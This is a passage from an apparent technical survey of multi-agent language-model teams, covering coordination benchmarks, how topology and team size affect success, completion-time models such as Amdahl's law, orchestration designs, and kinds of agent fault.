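| Model | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Leader election | Consensus | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
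| o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Every model in the table did better on consensus than on any local task, which is the opposite of what the theory might suggest. Part of the reason is the all-or-nothing scoring. If each of 30 links in a graph had an independent 96% chance of being free of conflict, the whole colouring would be valid only 29% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did leave 96% of links free of conflict on average, but it solved 58% of the colouring runs.

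Consensus may also be easier to reach than it sounds. The agents have no starting values to defend, and they are copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. If the model tends to choose 1, they could all answer 1 without learning anything from one another. A run with no messages would show how much of the score comes from this shared tendency.

The transcripts show that local tasks can still go wrong because all the agents write at the same time, so they can move from one conflict into another. In one colouring run, several agents noticed that too many of them were in Group 2 and switched to Group 3 together. "Message lag is confusing", one wrote. In a matching run, two neighbours each told the other in round 2 that they were pursuing someone else. Both of those pairings failed, but neither agent wrote again. Each had acted on what Lyu and colleagues call a stale view, and both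 ended without a partner.

Other teams agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or never discussed one. This problem should get worse as the network grows, because a proposed strategy needs more rounds to reach everyone and rival proposals have more time to spread.

Grötschla and colleagues then tested networks of 20 to 100 agents with one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 81 graphs. They allowed 2D + 1 rounds for every task. Success declined steadily with size and was near zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. The strict scoring accounts for some of that decline, because one bad answer in a hundred fails the run. Long histories may account for more of it, since even at 8 and 16 agents the researchers needed models that could handle more than 16,000 tokens.

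### The same tasks in MAFBench

Orogat and colleagues used these five tasks in MAFBench to compare structures at 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents. They kept the three graph families and added a chain, a hierarchy and a full mesh. Only the full mesh reached consensus consistently. As the small-world and scale-free graphs grew, agreement split into clusters, with a stable boundary between agents that had chosen 0 and those that had chosen 1. Agreement split most on the Delaunay graphs.

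The table gives results for 100 agents. They ran each setting once.

| Structure | Rounds, consensus | Tokens, consensus | Colouring | Vertex cover | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.7 million | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 5.7 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.3 million | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 8.3 million | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
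| Full mesh | 3 | 2.6 million | Not run | Not run | 0.42 |

The mesh used the fewest tokens on consensus, despite having the most channels, because it stopped after three rounds. Its messages must also have been short, since 100 agents that all write to one another for three rounds exchange 29,700 messages, and 2.6 million tokens is fewer than 90 per message. With 500-token reports, the same three rounds would have used almost 15 million tokens.

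Orogat and colleagues label a column "rounds to converge", but its figures match the limit of 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter. A mesh has a diameter of 1 and so gets three rounds. Chains of 4, 8 and 16 agents, with diameters of 3, 7 and 15, took 7, 15 and 31 rounds. Three rounds is therefore the limit set for the mesh, and its agents may have agreed earlier. The researchers left out chains of 50 and 100 agents because they would have needed more than 40 rounds (the formula gives 99 and 199).

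This limit also makes the mesh's poor matching scores, 0.24 with 50 agents and 0.42 with 100, hard to interpret. Matching is hard in any large mesh because each of 50 agents, for example, has 49 possible partners, and if everyone proposes at once, few proposals will be mutual. But the mesh also had only three rounds, while the scale-free graph had eleven. At 16 agents and below, every structure had at least eight. A mesh with eleven rounds might do much better, so the result does not separate the effect of many neighbours from that of few rounds.

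The colouring score of 0.97 in the table is weak evidence that the agents coordinated, because random guessing could score almost as well. A single run scored all-or-nothing can only give 0 or 1, so a score of 0.98 must reflect partial credit, probably the share of links without a conflict. On that measure, agents choosing at random among Δ + 1 groups have an expected score of Δ/(Δ + 1), where Δ is the number of neighbours the busiest agent has. This is 0.95 when Δ is 19, and a scale-free graph of 100 agents can easily have a hub of that size.

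At least one entry looks like a mistake. The Delaunay graph's matching and consensus runs have the same token count and the same running time (1,400 seconds), which suggests that someone copied figures from one row into the other. The matching score of zero is also suspicious, because it means that none of the 100 agents ended up in a consistent position, and random choices would normally produce a few pairs.

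### Whether the two studies conflict

Grötschla and colleagues found near-perfect consensus on mostly sparse graphs for several models, but Orogat and colleagues found that only a full mesh was reliable. Neither the round limit nor the scoring can explain the difference, because both studies allowed 2D + 1 rounds for consensus and counted a run as a success only if every agent gave the same value.

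Network size explains much of the difference in results. The near-perfect scores come from networks of 4 to 16 agents, and the clearest failures in MAFBench occurred in larger ones. Consensus also failed when Grötschla and colleagues scaled their own networks up to 100 agents. In addition, some of the smallest graphs are not sparse. MAFBench's four-agent small-world graph had a limit of three rounds, which means that its diameter was 1 and it was a full mesh, as was one of the four-agent graphs in AgentsNet.

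The choice of model matters at least as much. At 4 to 16 agents, consensus scores on the same graphs ranged from 0.67 for Llama 4 Scout to 1.00 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Orogat and colleagues held the model constant but do not name it for these runs. If it was about as good as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached consensus 85% of the time, there would be a 77% chance of at least one failure in nine runs, one for each of the three graph families at each of the three small sizes. A reader could easily mistake that failure for an effect of topology.

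Single runs also make some of MAFBench's other results hard to interpret. The chain scored 1.0 on matching with 4 agents, 0.5 with 8 and 1.0 with 16, and nothing about chains would explain the drop at 8 agents.

Together, the two studies suggest that a capable model can reach agreement on a sparse graph of up to about 16 agents. At 50 or 100 agents, the models tested mostly failed to agree, even with enough rounds for information to cross the graph. A full mesh made agreement much easier at those sizes, at least when the messages were short. Grötschla and colleagues used a single inexpensive model from 2025 for all their large networks, so the size at which a current model would begin to fail is unknown.

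### When each agent holds part of the information

Choosing 0 or 1 requires very little information. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, set a harder problem by splitting the input itself among 2 to 100 agents. No agent could answer from its own part, and every agent had to submit the full answer. The 30 tasks fall into three levels:

- **Level I** needs only a total or a maximum, so each agent can send one partial result to a collector.
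- **Level II** depends mainly on neighbouring parts of the data, as in a running total.
- **Level III** can require information from everyone, as in sorting a list spread over the whole team.

The researchers did not assign a topology. Depending on the run, agents could write to chosen individuals, broadcast to everyone or share files. Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so a larger team also had a larger problem to solve. To allow for this, they also gave the whole input to a single agent for comparison. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives the single agent's success rate and then the team's, which is the percentage of its agents that got the right answer.

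| Team size | Level I: single, team | Level II: single, team | Level III: single, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.7, 82.0 | 90.0, 62.0 | 80.0, 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7, 51.3 | 73.3, 22.0 | 60.0, 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3, 18.0 | 30.0, 6.0 | 26.7, 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0, 10.0 | 13.3, 5.0 | 10.0, 0.0 |

The single agent outperformed the teams at every size and level. Its score also fell sharply as the input grew, so some of the decline in larger teams comes from the larger input rather than from coordination. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, scored higher but showed a similar pattern. With 100 agents, it scored 40.6% on Level I and zero on Level III.

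These results show what a team loses by splitting an input that one agent could have read, but not how a team compares when the input is too long for any single context window, which is the main reason for splitting it.

The agents often found a sensible topology without being told to. To find a maximum, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, forming a star. For the running total, they wrote mostly to their neighbours, and for sorting, nearly everyone wrote to everyone. But according to Liu and colleagues, a self-appointed leader made Level III results worse, because the leader had too much data to process. The leader was overloaded in the same way as the hub in the 64-worker example.

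Messages per agent did not keep pace with team size. Liu and colleagues report communication density, the number of messages sent divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 2.80 with 2 agents to 0.14 with 100. Multiplying density by the number of possible recipients gives about 3 messages per agent with 2 agents, 11 with 10, 14 with 20, 12 with 50 and 14 with 100. Beyond 20 agents, each agent sent no more messages than before, so it could write to only a shrinking share of its teammates. That many messages is plenty when one collector needs a single number from each agent, but far too few if every agent has to hear from every other directly.

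Liu and colleagues argue that the agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. Their classification of about 300 runs, in which a run could fail in more than one way, only partly supports this. In 28.6% of the runs, an agent had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. In 37.2%, the most common failure, an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 teammates and gave 208 instead of 114. In 29.9% of the runs, the agents disagreed, as when a team of 100 produced twelve different checksums.

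Ordinary software could prevent many of the early answers by rejecting submissions until every part of the data has been counted. Arithmetic mistakes would need a different fix, such as having a program do the calculation.

Sharing files did not solve the problem. Of the three methods, it had the lowest success rate with DeepSeek-V3.1 (31.5%, against 40.4% for broadcasting) and the second highest with the other two models. Agents that can read every file still have to combine the information in them.

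### Designs for larger teams

Since the early days of language-model teams, researchers have looked for ways to limit how much each agent reads. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared a central planner, a decentralised dialogue among robots and two hybrids on four simulated tasks with increasing numbers of robots. One hybrid had the best success rate on all four tasks and scaled best. In it, a central planner proposes a joint plan, an agent for each robot checks its own part, and the planner revises the plan if an agent objects. The work is divided much as the theory would suggest, since an agent can check one robot's moves locally, but fitting all the moves together requires a global view.

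*Scaling Large-Language-Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced MacNet, which ran networks of more than a thousand agents. Its graphs have no cycles, so work flows one way, and agents pass on the latest version of the product without the conversation that led to it. As agents were added, quality followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then levelling off. Irregular graphs did better than regular ones.

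MacNet's results with a thousand agents are compatible with the near-total failure at a hundred agents in AgentsNet because the tasks differ. In MacNet, each agent improves a draft and passes it on. It doesn't have to agree with agents on the far side of the graph, and an imperfect draft still earns credit.

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) reports runs with 8 to 512 agents in which delegation and disagreement grew faster than the merging of results. That would fit the reading problem described above, but the data give reason for caution. Venkatesh and Cui fit a curve to the sizes of four kinds of event on four kinds of task, which gives sixteen comparisons between topologies. In all sixteen, the exponents for the star and the mesh are exactly 0.16 and 0.30 below the chain's. Separate measurements would hardly ever differ by such constant amounts,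 so the figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), from Meta, treats reading as a central obstacle, because the amount to read grows with the group and useful posts get lost among work of unknown quality. A shared board does not solve either problem by itself. The paper's system, ScaleMAS, also coordinates agents through a shared medium but aims to fix both problems. On four tasks it outperformed all-to-all debate, a coordinator with sub-agents, a blackboard-style system and parallel agents that did not communicate, and it used less computation. The researchers report gains in teams of up to 128 agents. When they compared teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, however, performance improved on every benchmark up to eight agents, but whether it improved further at 16 depended on the task.

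## How does structure change the time a team takes to finish?

Adding agents makes a job finish sooner only if it shortens the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. An agent outside that path can take longer without delaying the job, as long as its branch does not become the longest.

### Completion time by structure

Let t₁, …, tₙ be the times that n agents take to finish their parts, P the time an orchestrator takes to plan, and M the time it takes to merge the results.

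- **Chain:** t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.
- **Star:** P + max(t₁, …, tₙ) + M for each round.
- **Tree:** the star formula at every level, with each manager's whole branch counting as one worker.
- **Mesh:** the slowest agent's time in each round, added up over the rounds. If the same agent is equally slow every time, r rounds take r × max(t₁, …, tₙ).

Suppose three agents take 60 seconds each and a fourth takes 180. Planning and merging take 20 seconds each, and agents in the mesh hold two rounds of discussion, taking their usual time in each.

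| Structure | Calculation | With the slow agent | If all four take 60 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 60 + 60 + 60 + 180 | 360 s | 240 s |
| Star, one round | 20 + 180 + 20 | 220 s | 100 s |
| Tree, two managers with two workers each | 20 + 20 + 180 + 20 + 20 | 260 s | 140 s |
| Mesh, two rounds | 180 + 180 | 360 s | 120 s |

The slow agent adds 120 seconds to the chain, the star and the tree, but 240 seconds to the mesh, because its teammates wait for it twice. If it is slow only once, perhaps because a web search hangs, the mesh takes 180 + 60 = 240 seconds. Such delays hold up large teams more often. If each agent has a 5% chance of being slow in a given round, a team of four has a 19% chance of waiting for at least one slow agent, and a team of twenty has a 64% chance.

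The best remedy depends on why the agent finishes late. If its part is bigger than the others, the orchestrator can split it into three 60-second pieces. Four agents can then finish the team's six pieces in 120 seconds, reducing the star's total time from 220 seconds to 160. If the agent itself is slow, smaller pieces help only when faster teammates can take some of them.

The formulas leave out the time taken by the surrounding software, which can be longer than the time taken by the model. This happened when Orogat and colleagues used Concordia to do a simple sum.

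### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described how much time extra processors can save on a fixed job. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on s processors, the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

For five agents on a job that is 90% parallel, this gives a speedup of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/5), or about 3.6. The remaining 10% takes as long as before, so no number of agents can make the job more than ten times as fast.

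| Parallel share | Two agents | Five agents | Unlimited agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.8× | 3.6× | 10× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2× |
| 20% | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.25× |

The law assumes that coordination takes no time. To correct for this in teams of agents, *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency E between 0 and 1. With E = 0.5, five agents on the 90% parallel job get a speedup of about 2.2 instead of 3.6. The formula is a rule of thumb. If E stays constant, it predicts that every extra agent saves some time. It can describe a team that slows down as it grows only if E falls quickly with team size.

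### Assigned work against self-chosen work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared Amdahl's law with the measured speed of coding teams. They used three jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing SVG images. Each job had twenty subtasks, and each subtask was to write one Python function in its own file and pass the researchers' tests.

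Every job came in three versions, which differed in how many functions formed a chain, each depending on the one before. The table gives two limits on how much five agents can speed up a job. One of them, the critical-path limit, assumes that all functions take equally long.

| Version | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's law | Critical-path limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
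| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6× | 5× |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7× | 2× |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2× | 1.25× |

The limits differ because Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else can happen during the serial part. In these jobs, one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote independent functions. A well-organised team could therefore in principle exceed Amdahl's curve, which Mieczkowski and colleagues treat as the ceiling.

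Each team had one to five members, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). The researchers ran each combination five times. In every round, each agent saw a list of the subtasks with their status and owners. All the agents then replied at once, and software carried out the actions they requested, such as claiming a subtask, editing a file or running the tests.

In one experiment, a program divided the subtasks among the agents before the run and gave each chain of dependent subtasks to a single agent. In the other, the agents chose their own subtasks and discussed who would do what. The table gives medians.

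| Measure | Work assigned in advance | Work chosen by the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Straggler gap per round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |
| Token multiple minus speedup | 0.02 | 1.17 |

The typical self-organising team had a speedup of 0.88, meaning it took about 14% longer than one agent working alone. With assigned work, speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with the largest on highly parallel jobs and almost no gain on serial ones. Even on the highly parallel jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the speedup the law predicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed near it.

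Agents that chose their own work got in one another's way in three ways:

- **Concurrent writes.** Two or more agents edited the same file in the same round, and one silently overwrote the other's work.
- **Rewrites.** An agent replaced a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round.
- **Work out of order.** An agent tried to write a function before the functions it depended on existed.

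In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function. Two of them described how they would round, one to two decimal places and the other to three. The repository locked files only during writing, which did not stop several agents from planning the same work.

The self-organising teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens writing to its teammates but finished nothing. In a mixed job with Gemini, 45% of replies contributed nothing, including one in which an agent offered to "stand by and cheer them on". A Claude agent sent the same message thirteen rounds in a row, saying that it was blocked on one subtask and that the code for the next eleven was already written.

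Self-organising teams had a smaller straggler gap, which is the number of seconds by which the slowest reply in a round exceeds the average. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute this to flexibility, since a fast agent can pick up work that a slow one has not started. When work was assigned, the gap was wider on mixed jobs (3.91 seconds) than on highly parallel ones (1.73 seconds), because some agents had a long chain to write and others had little to do.

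But the gap is measured per round, and a team with many idle rounds waits through it more often. For example, waiting 1.42 seconds in each of twenty rounds takes longer than waiting 2.64 seconds in each of ten. Any time the self-organising teams saved on stragglers was less than the time they lost elsewhere.

Token use often grew faster than speed. On serial jobs, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. When agents chose their own work, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

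The paper calls the teams with assigned work centralised, but a program divided their work before the run. No orchestrator planned, relayed messages or merged results during the run, so P and M in the star formula were both zero. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of starting with a good division of labour. A live orchestrator would first have to work out which functions depended on which, and might get it wrong.

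Agents reported when a subtask was done, and the software did not check that the code passed its tests, so a fast run could have ended with broken code. The researchers also repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds, up to twice. All 91 retries occurred in teams that chose their own work, 60 of them with GPT-5.2. Leaving out the slowest runs makes those teams look faster than they were, so the true difference is probably larger than 1.36 against 0.88.

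### Adding a live orchestrator

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed teams that did have a live orchestrator in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*. They tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding agents that can create sub-agents and hand work to them. On one task, which involved building the processor, graphics and sound of a simulated games console, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for sub-agents.

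That much waiting does not necessarily slow a team. The hub of a star always waits while its workers work. In the four-agent example it would wait for 180 of 220 seconds, or 82%, yet the star would still finish sooner than the chain. Waiting delays the team when it lengthens the critical path, for instance when a worker cannot continue until the orchestrator passes on a result that another worker already has.

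Mao and colleagues' alternative, DeLM, has no main agent. Agents take tasks from a shared queue, which gives each task to the first agent that claims it and shows what every agent is working on. They post short findings to a shared log as soon as a result is usable, even if it is unfinished, and no agent waits for a round to end. Each agent submits its own complete solution, using parts that its teammates have built.

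The table gives the average time and total cost per task on ten long jobs from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a computer's command line. AOrchestra is a research system whose orchestrator creates workers as needed but does not run them in parallel.

| Setup | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 26.9 min, $9.01 | 130.8 min, $20.31 |
| Main agent with built-in sub-agents | 20.0 min, $25.80 | 138.6 min, $30.88 |
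| AOrchestra | 25.8 min, $11.94 | 157.2 min, $24.22 |
| DeLM, two agents | 17.5 min, $13.65 | 64.8 min, $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 13.2 min, $23.90 | 52.5 min, $29.98 |

Sub-agents made GPT-6 Astra 1.34 times as fast at 2.9 times the cost, and made Claude Opus 5.5 slightly slower. Mao and colleagues found in the logs that sub-agents repeated one another's investigations and main agents added rounds of testing and review. On ten software-engineering jobs, sub-agents cut Claude Code's success rate from 72% to 50%, partly because the program shuts down unfinished sub-agents after waiting ten minutes for them, which can lose their work.

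With both models, DeLM was faster than a single agent, which seems to contradict Mieczkowski and colleagues' finding that self-organising teams were slower. Agents in both systems could see a list of tasks and owners, but those in the self-organising teams all replied at once, so several could start on the same function before the list showed that anyone had claimed it. DeLM's queue processes each claim as it arrives. Job size probably matters too, because discussing who should write a short function can take as long as the few seconds needed to write it, whereas DeLM's agents worked for many minutes.

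Experiments that removed parts of DeLM support the first explanation. When agents could not see who was working on what, two GPT-6 Astra agents ran at 0.87 times the speed of one, and two Claude Opus 5.5 agents ran at 0.82 times the speed of one. The pair also fell back to roughly the speed of one agent when agents had to finish a task before sharing anything, or when direct messages replaced the shared log.

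All ten jobs had taken Codex between 15 minutes and an hour, so the results do not cover short jobs. Individual timings also vary too much to fit Amdahl's law. On the games console, GPT-6 Astra took 27.0 minutes alone, 20.9 with two agents and 7.5 with four. If 45% of the work could run in parallel, the law would match the two-agent result but predict a speedup of only 1.5 with four agents. The actual speedup was 3.6. With two agents, one had to build both the processor and the sound, while a team of four could give each component its own agent.

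### Deciding when to split the work

A scheduler can estimate in advance whether parallel work will pay off. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, compare the sum of the subtask times with

max(t₁, …, tₙ) + re-exploration + alignment.

Re-exploration is the time workers spend rediscovering what the orchestrator already knows, and alignment is the time spent making their outputs fit together. In the four-agent example, working in parallel saves 180 seconds before counting these delays. If re-exploration takes 50 seconds and alignment takes 140, the team needs 370 seconds, ten more than one agent doing everything in order.

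Language models are poor at estimating how long their own work will take, partly because they answer with the time a human engineer would need. When Lin and colleagues asked for predictions on 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.16 for time and 0.77 for output length. SquidAgent therefore compares workloads in output tokens.

SquidAgent's orchestrator sorts the subtasks into layers, so that no subtask depends on another in the same layer. It runs a layer in parallel only if the estimated cost of running it in sequence is more than 1.9 times the parallel cost. Each worker starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so that it repeats less of the exploration already done. To reduce the work of alignment, the orchestrator first writes down shared conventions on names, formats and interfaces, the kind of decisions that Yan's two Flappy Bird agents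 did not share.

On nine coding and writing jobs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code without added orchestration, and a model that graded the results scored both about equally. SquidAgent's speed depended a good deal on choosing what not to parallelise. When Lin and colleagues made it run every eligible layer in parallel, its output on four of the jobs fell from 42.9 to 29.1 words per second. One of those jobs was a mathematics reference with six chapters and four appendices full of cross-references. The team produced 34–41 words per second when it wrote the appendices in parallel and 45–51 when it wrote them in order.

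Lin and colleagues picked the threshold of 1.9 from runs on that same reference, so it may suit the test jobs better than new ones. Their method also works best when agents spend most of their time writing. In the runs that *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analysed, tools took 54–73% of the time, depending on the model. Even a model that replied instantly would make such runs only 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast.

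### Dealing with stragglers

MapReduce, a distributed system for processing large amounts of data, deals with stragglers by giving a late task to a second machine and keeping whichever result arrives first. In the four-agent star, the orchestrator could start a second copy of the slow part as soon as the other three agents finish. If the copy takes 60 seconds, the job takes 160 seconds instead of 220. The team does some work twice, and saves no time if the part is slow because it is large.

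*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* describes M1-Parallel, a system that starts several teams on the same job, lets them follow different plans and can stop early. It completed jobs up to 2.2 times as fast without reducing accuracy. Running teams in parallel can therefore speed up even jobs whose steps must be done in order, because different plans take different amounts of time.

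### Training a team to shorten its critical path

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *LAMaS*, train a small neural network to choose a team's structure for each question. The network picks from a set of operators, which are units of work such as drafting an answer, revising it, running tests or choosing among candidates. During training, each operator o receives a reward:

R(o) = λ_S × S/S₀ − λ_t × w(o) × T − λ_c × C

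S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, S₀ is the target accuracy, T is the total time and C is the total cost. The λs set how much each part counts. The weight w(o) = ℓ(o)/T assigns responsibility for the delay to operator o, where ℓ(o) is the duration of the longest path through o.

In the four-agent star, the path through the slow worker takes the full 220 seconds, so that worker has a weight of 1. The path through a fast worker takes 20 + 60 + 20 = 100 seconds, so each fast worker has a weight of 0.45. Planning and merging also have a weight of 1, because every path includes them. If all operators had the same weight, training would favour removing the fast workers as strongly as removing the slow one, even though removing the fast workers saves no time.

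The weight on accuracy, λ_S, rises whenever accuracy falls below the target, so the network cannot simply gain speed by giving up correct answers. A second small network, the controller, runs each time an operator finishes. Its inputs are the question, how much of the plan is complete and how closely the answers agree, and it can cancel operators that have not started.

The table gives the average seconds per question with GPT-4o mini. For each benchmark, it shows the fastest of three rival systems that also learn how to organise a team.

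| Benchmark | Fastest rival | LAMaS, no training for speed | LAMaS, equal weights | LAMaS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.3 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 47.3 | 35.6 | 23.4 | 21.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.7 | 35.3 | 31.3 | 28.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 46.7 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

Shi and colleagues report that LAMaS takes 55.6–75.6% less time than its most accurate rival. It takes 53–68% less time than its fastest rival, with accuracy as good or slightly better. But LAMaS was already faster than its rivals without any training for speed, so much of the difference is unrelated to the critical path. Training for speed cut its time by a further 19–41%. Only a small part of that cut came from the critical-path weights, which made LAMaS 8–10% faster than equal weights did.

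Prompting the model once to reason step by step was faster than LAMaS on all four benchmarks, though less accurate. On GSM8K, it took 6.9 seconds and answered 89.0% of questions correctly, compared with 93.7% for LAMaS.

The same experiments show that using fewer tokens does not always save time, because only calls on the critical path delay the answer. On GSM8K, generating five solutions at once and then choosing one cost 0.19 cents per question and took 10.6 seconds. The GDesigner team cost 0.18 cents but took 32.3 seconds because its agents had to wait for one another.

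Cutting agents indiscriminately has the same weakness. When Shi and colleagues removed half of GDesigner's agents at random, its cost on GSM8K fell by 37% and its time by 34%, but its accuracy dropped by about two percentage points. When they instead trained GDesigner with their own method, its cost fell by 32% and its time by 36%, and it kept its accuracy.

### Clinical workloads from 5 to 80 tasks

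A larger workload can also change which structure is faster. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 short medical tasks. Each task was to find research abstracts, extract details from a hospital discharge note or calculate a drug dose. A single agent received the whole batch in one conversation and could use every tool. In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker, which had only the tool it needed.

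The researchers tested four models with ten batches of each size. Pooled across the models, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% in batches of 5 tasks to 65.3% in batches of 80, and the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini, the strongest model.

| GPT-4.1 mini | Single agent, 5 tasks | Team, 5 tasks | Single agent, 80 tasks | Team, 80 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
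| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 33.9% | 91.4% |
| Tokens | 25,000 | 3,700 | 3.9 million | 60,000 |
| Time relative to the single agent | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.36 |

The team took three times as long as the single agent on 5 tasks, but only about a third as long on 80. The paper gives these times in seconds, but they are probably milliseconds, since the single agent would otherwise have spent more than four days on one batch. The ratios are the same in either unit.

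The team was faster than the single agent on large batches. When the number of tasks rose 16-fold, from 5 to 80, the single agent's time grew 111-fold, because its history became longer with every task and the model had to reread that history at each step. The team's time grew 13.5-fold, roughly what one would expect if its workers had mostly run one after another. If they had all run at the same time, 80 tasks would have taken little longer than 5, so parallel work does not seem to explain why the team was faster.

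Keeping each task in a separate, short context therefore seems to have saved the time. An ordinary program could do the same with one agent by giving it one task at a time and clearing its history after each. Klang and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their study shows that 80 unrelated tasks should not share one conversation, but it doesn't show that the tasks need a team. Comparisons for the two weakest models are less certain because several of their large single-agent batches failed without returning a usable answer.

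A team gains little on short jobs that fit easily into one context. Sanabria (2026), in *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, compared a single agent with a team on 100 invented situations facing a Mars rover, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. Each system had to choose whether the rover should proceed, pause, take another route or ask for human review. In the team, specialists on telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning reported to an orchestrator, which made the decision. The team took considerably longer and used more tokens, but did not choose the right action more reliably. Even if the four specialists work in parallel, the team needs at least two model calls in sequence, while a single agent can answer in one.

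## What happens when an agent is wrong, fails or passes on something false?

A straggler delays its teammates but still delivers its work. Other faults leave a team with no answer or a false one. The faulty agent's position in the communication graph partly determines which outcome occurs.

### Four kinds of fault

A crash is the easiest fault to detect, because the agent stops sending messages and ordinary software can flag a missed deadline. In a stall, the agent keeps writing but the task makes no progress, as when two agents wait for each other. Nothing about a plausible wrong answer prompts a check. A hostile agent works against the team, for example because someone has tampered with its instructions. It can adapt its messages to what its teammates write.

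| Fault | Most exposed structure | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Chain, or a star that loses its hub | The remaining agents have no other route |
| Stall | Peer-to-peer team that must agree | Nobody has the power to end the discussion |
| Plausible wrong answer | Chain | Each agent builds on the previous one and sees no second version |
| Hostile agent | Star with a hostile hub | Everything the workers learn from one another passes through it |

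A group of independent agents survives the crash of any one of them, but the agents can't correct one another. Kim and colleagues report a log-based error amplification of 17.2 in such groups.

Wrong answers seem more common than missing ones. Of 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. The median error passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

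Some of those runs came from Magentic-One, a star whose orchestrator keeps a ledger of progress. The system detected a problem in 41% of its failed runs because the ledger flagged loops, but the orchestrator did not respond effectively. In 90% of them, the team already had evidence that contradicted the error but did not use it. An orchestrator is well placed to notice a stall, but it also needs a way to recover from it.

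*TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent teams, distinguishes hostile agents that produce contradictory or nonsensical output from those that persuade. The first kind is easier to detect but can still make a team less robust.

### Three small sums

Suppose each agent in a five-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. If the errors are independent, the chain succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A check after each step that caught and repaired half of the errors would raise the success rate of each step to 97.5% and that of the chain to 88%.

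Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and a program takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time, which is how often at least two agents are wrong. If all three are wrong on exactly the same questions, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, so the team is no more accurate than one agent. If they share half of their errors and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time.

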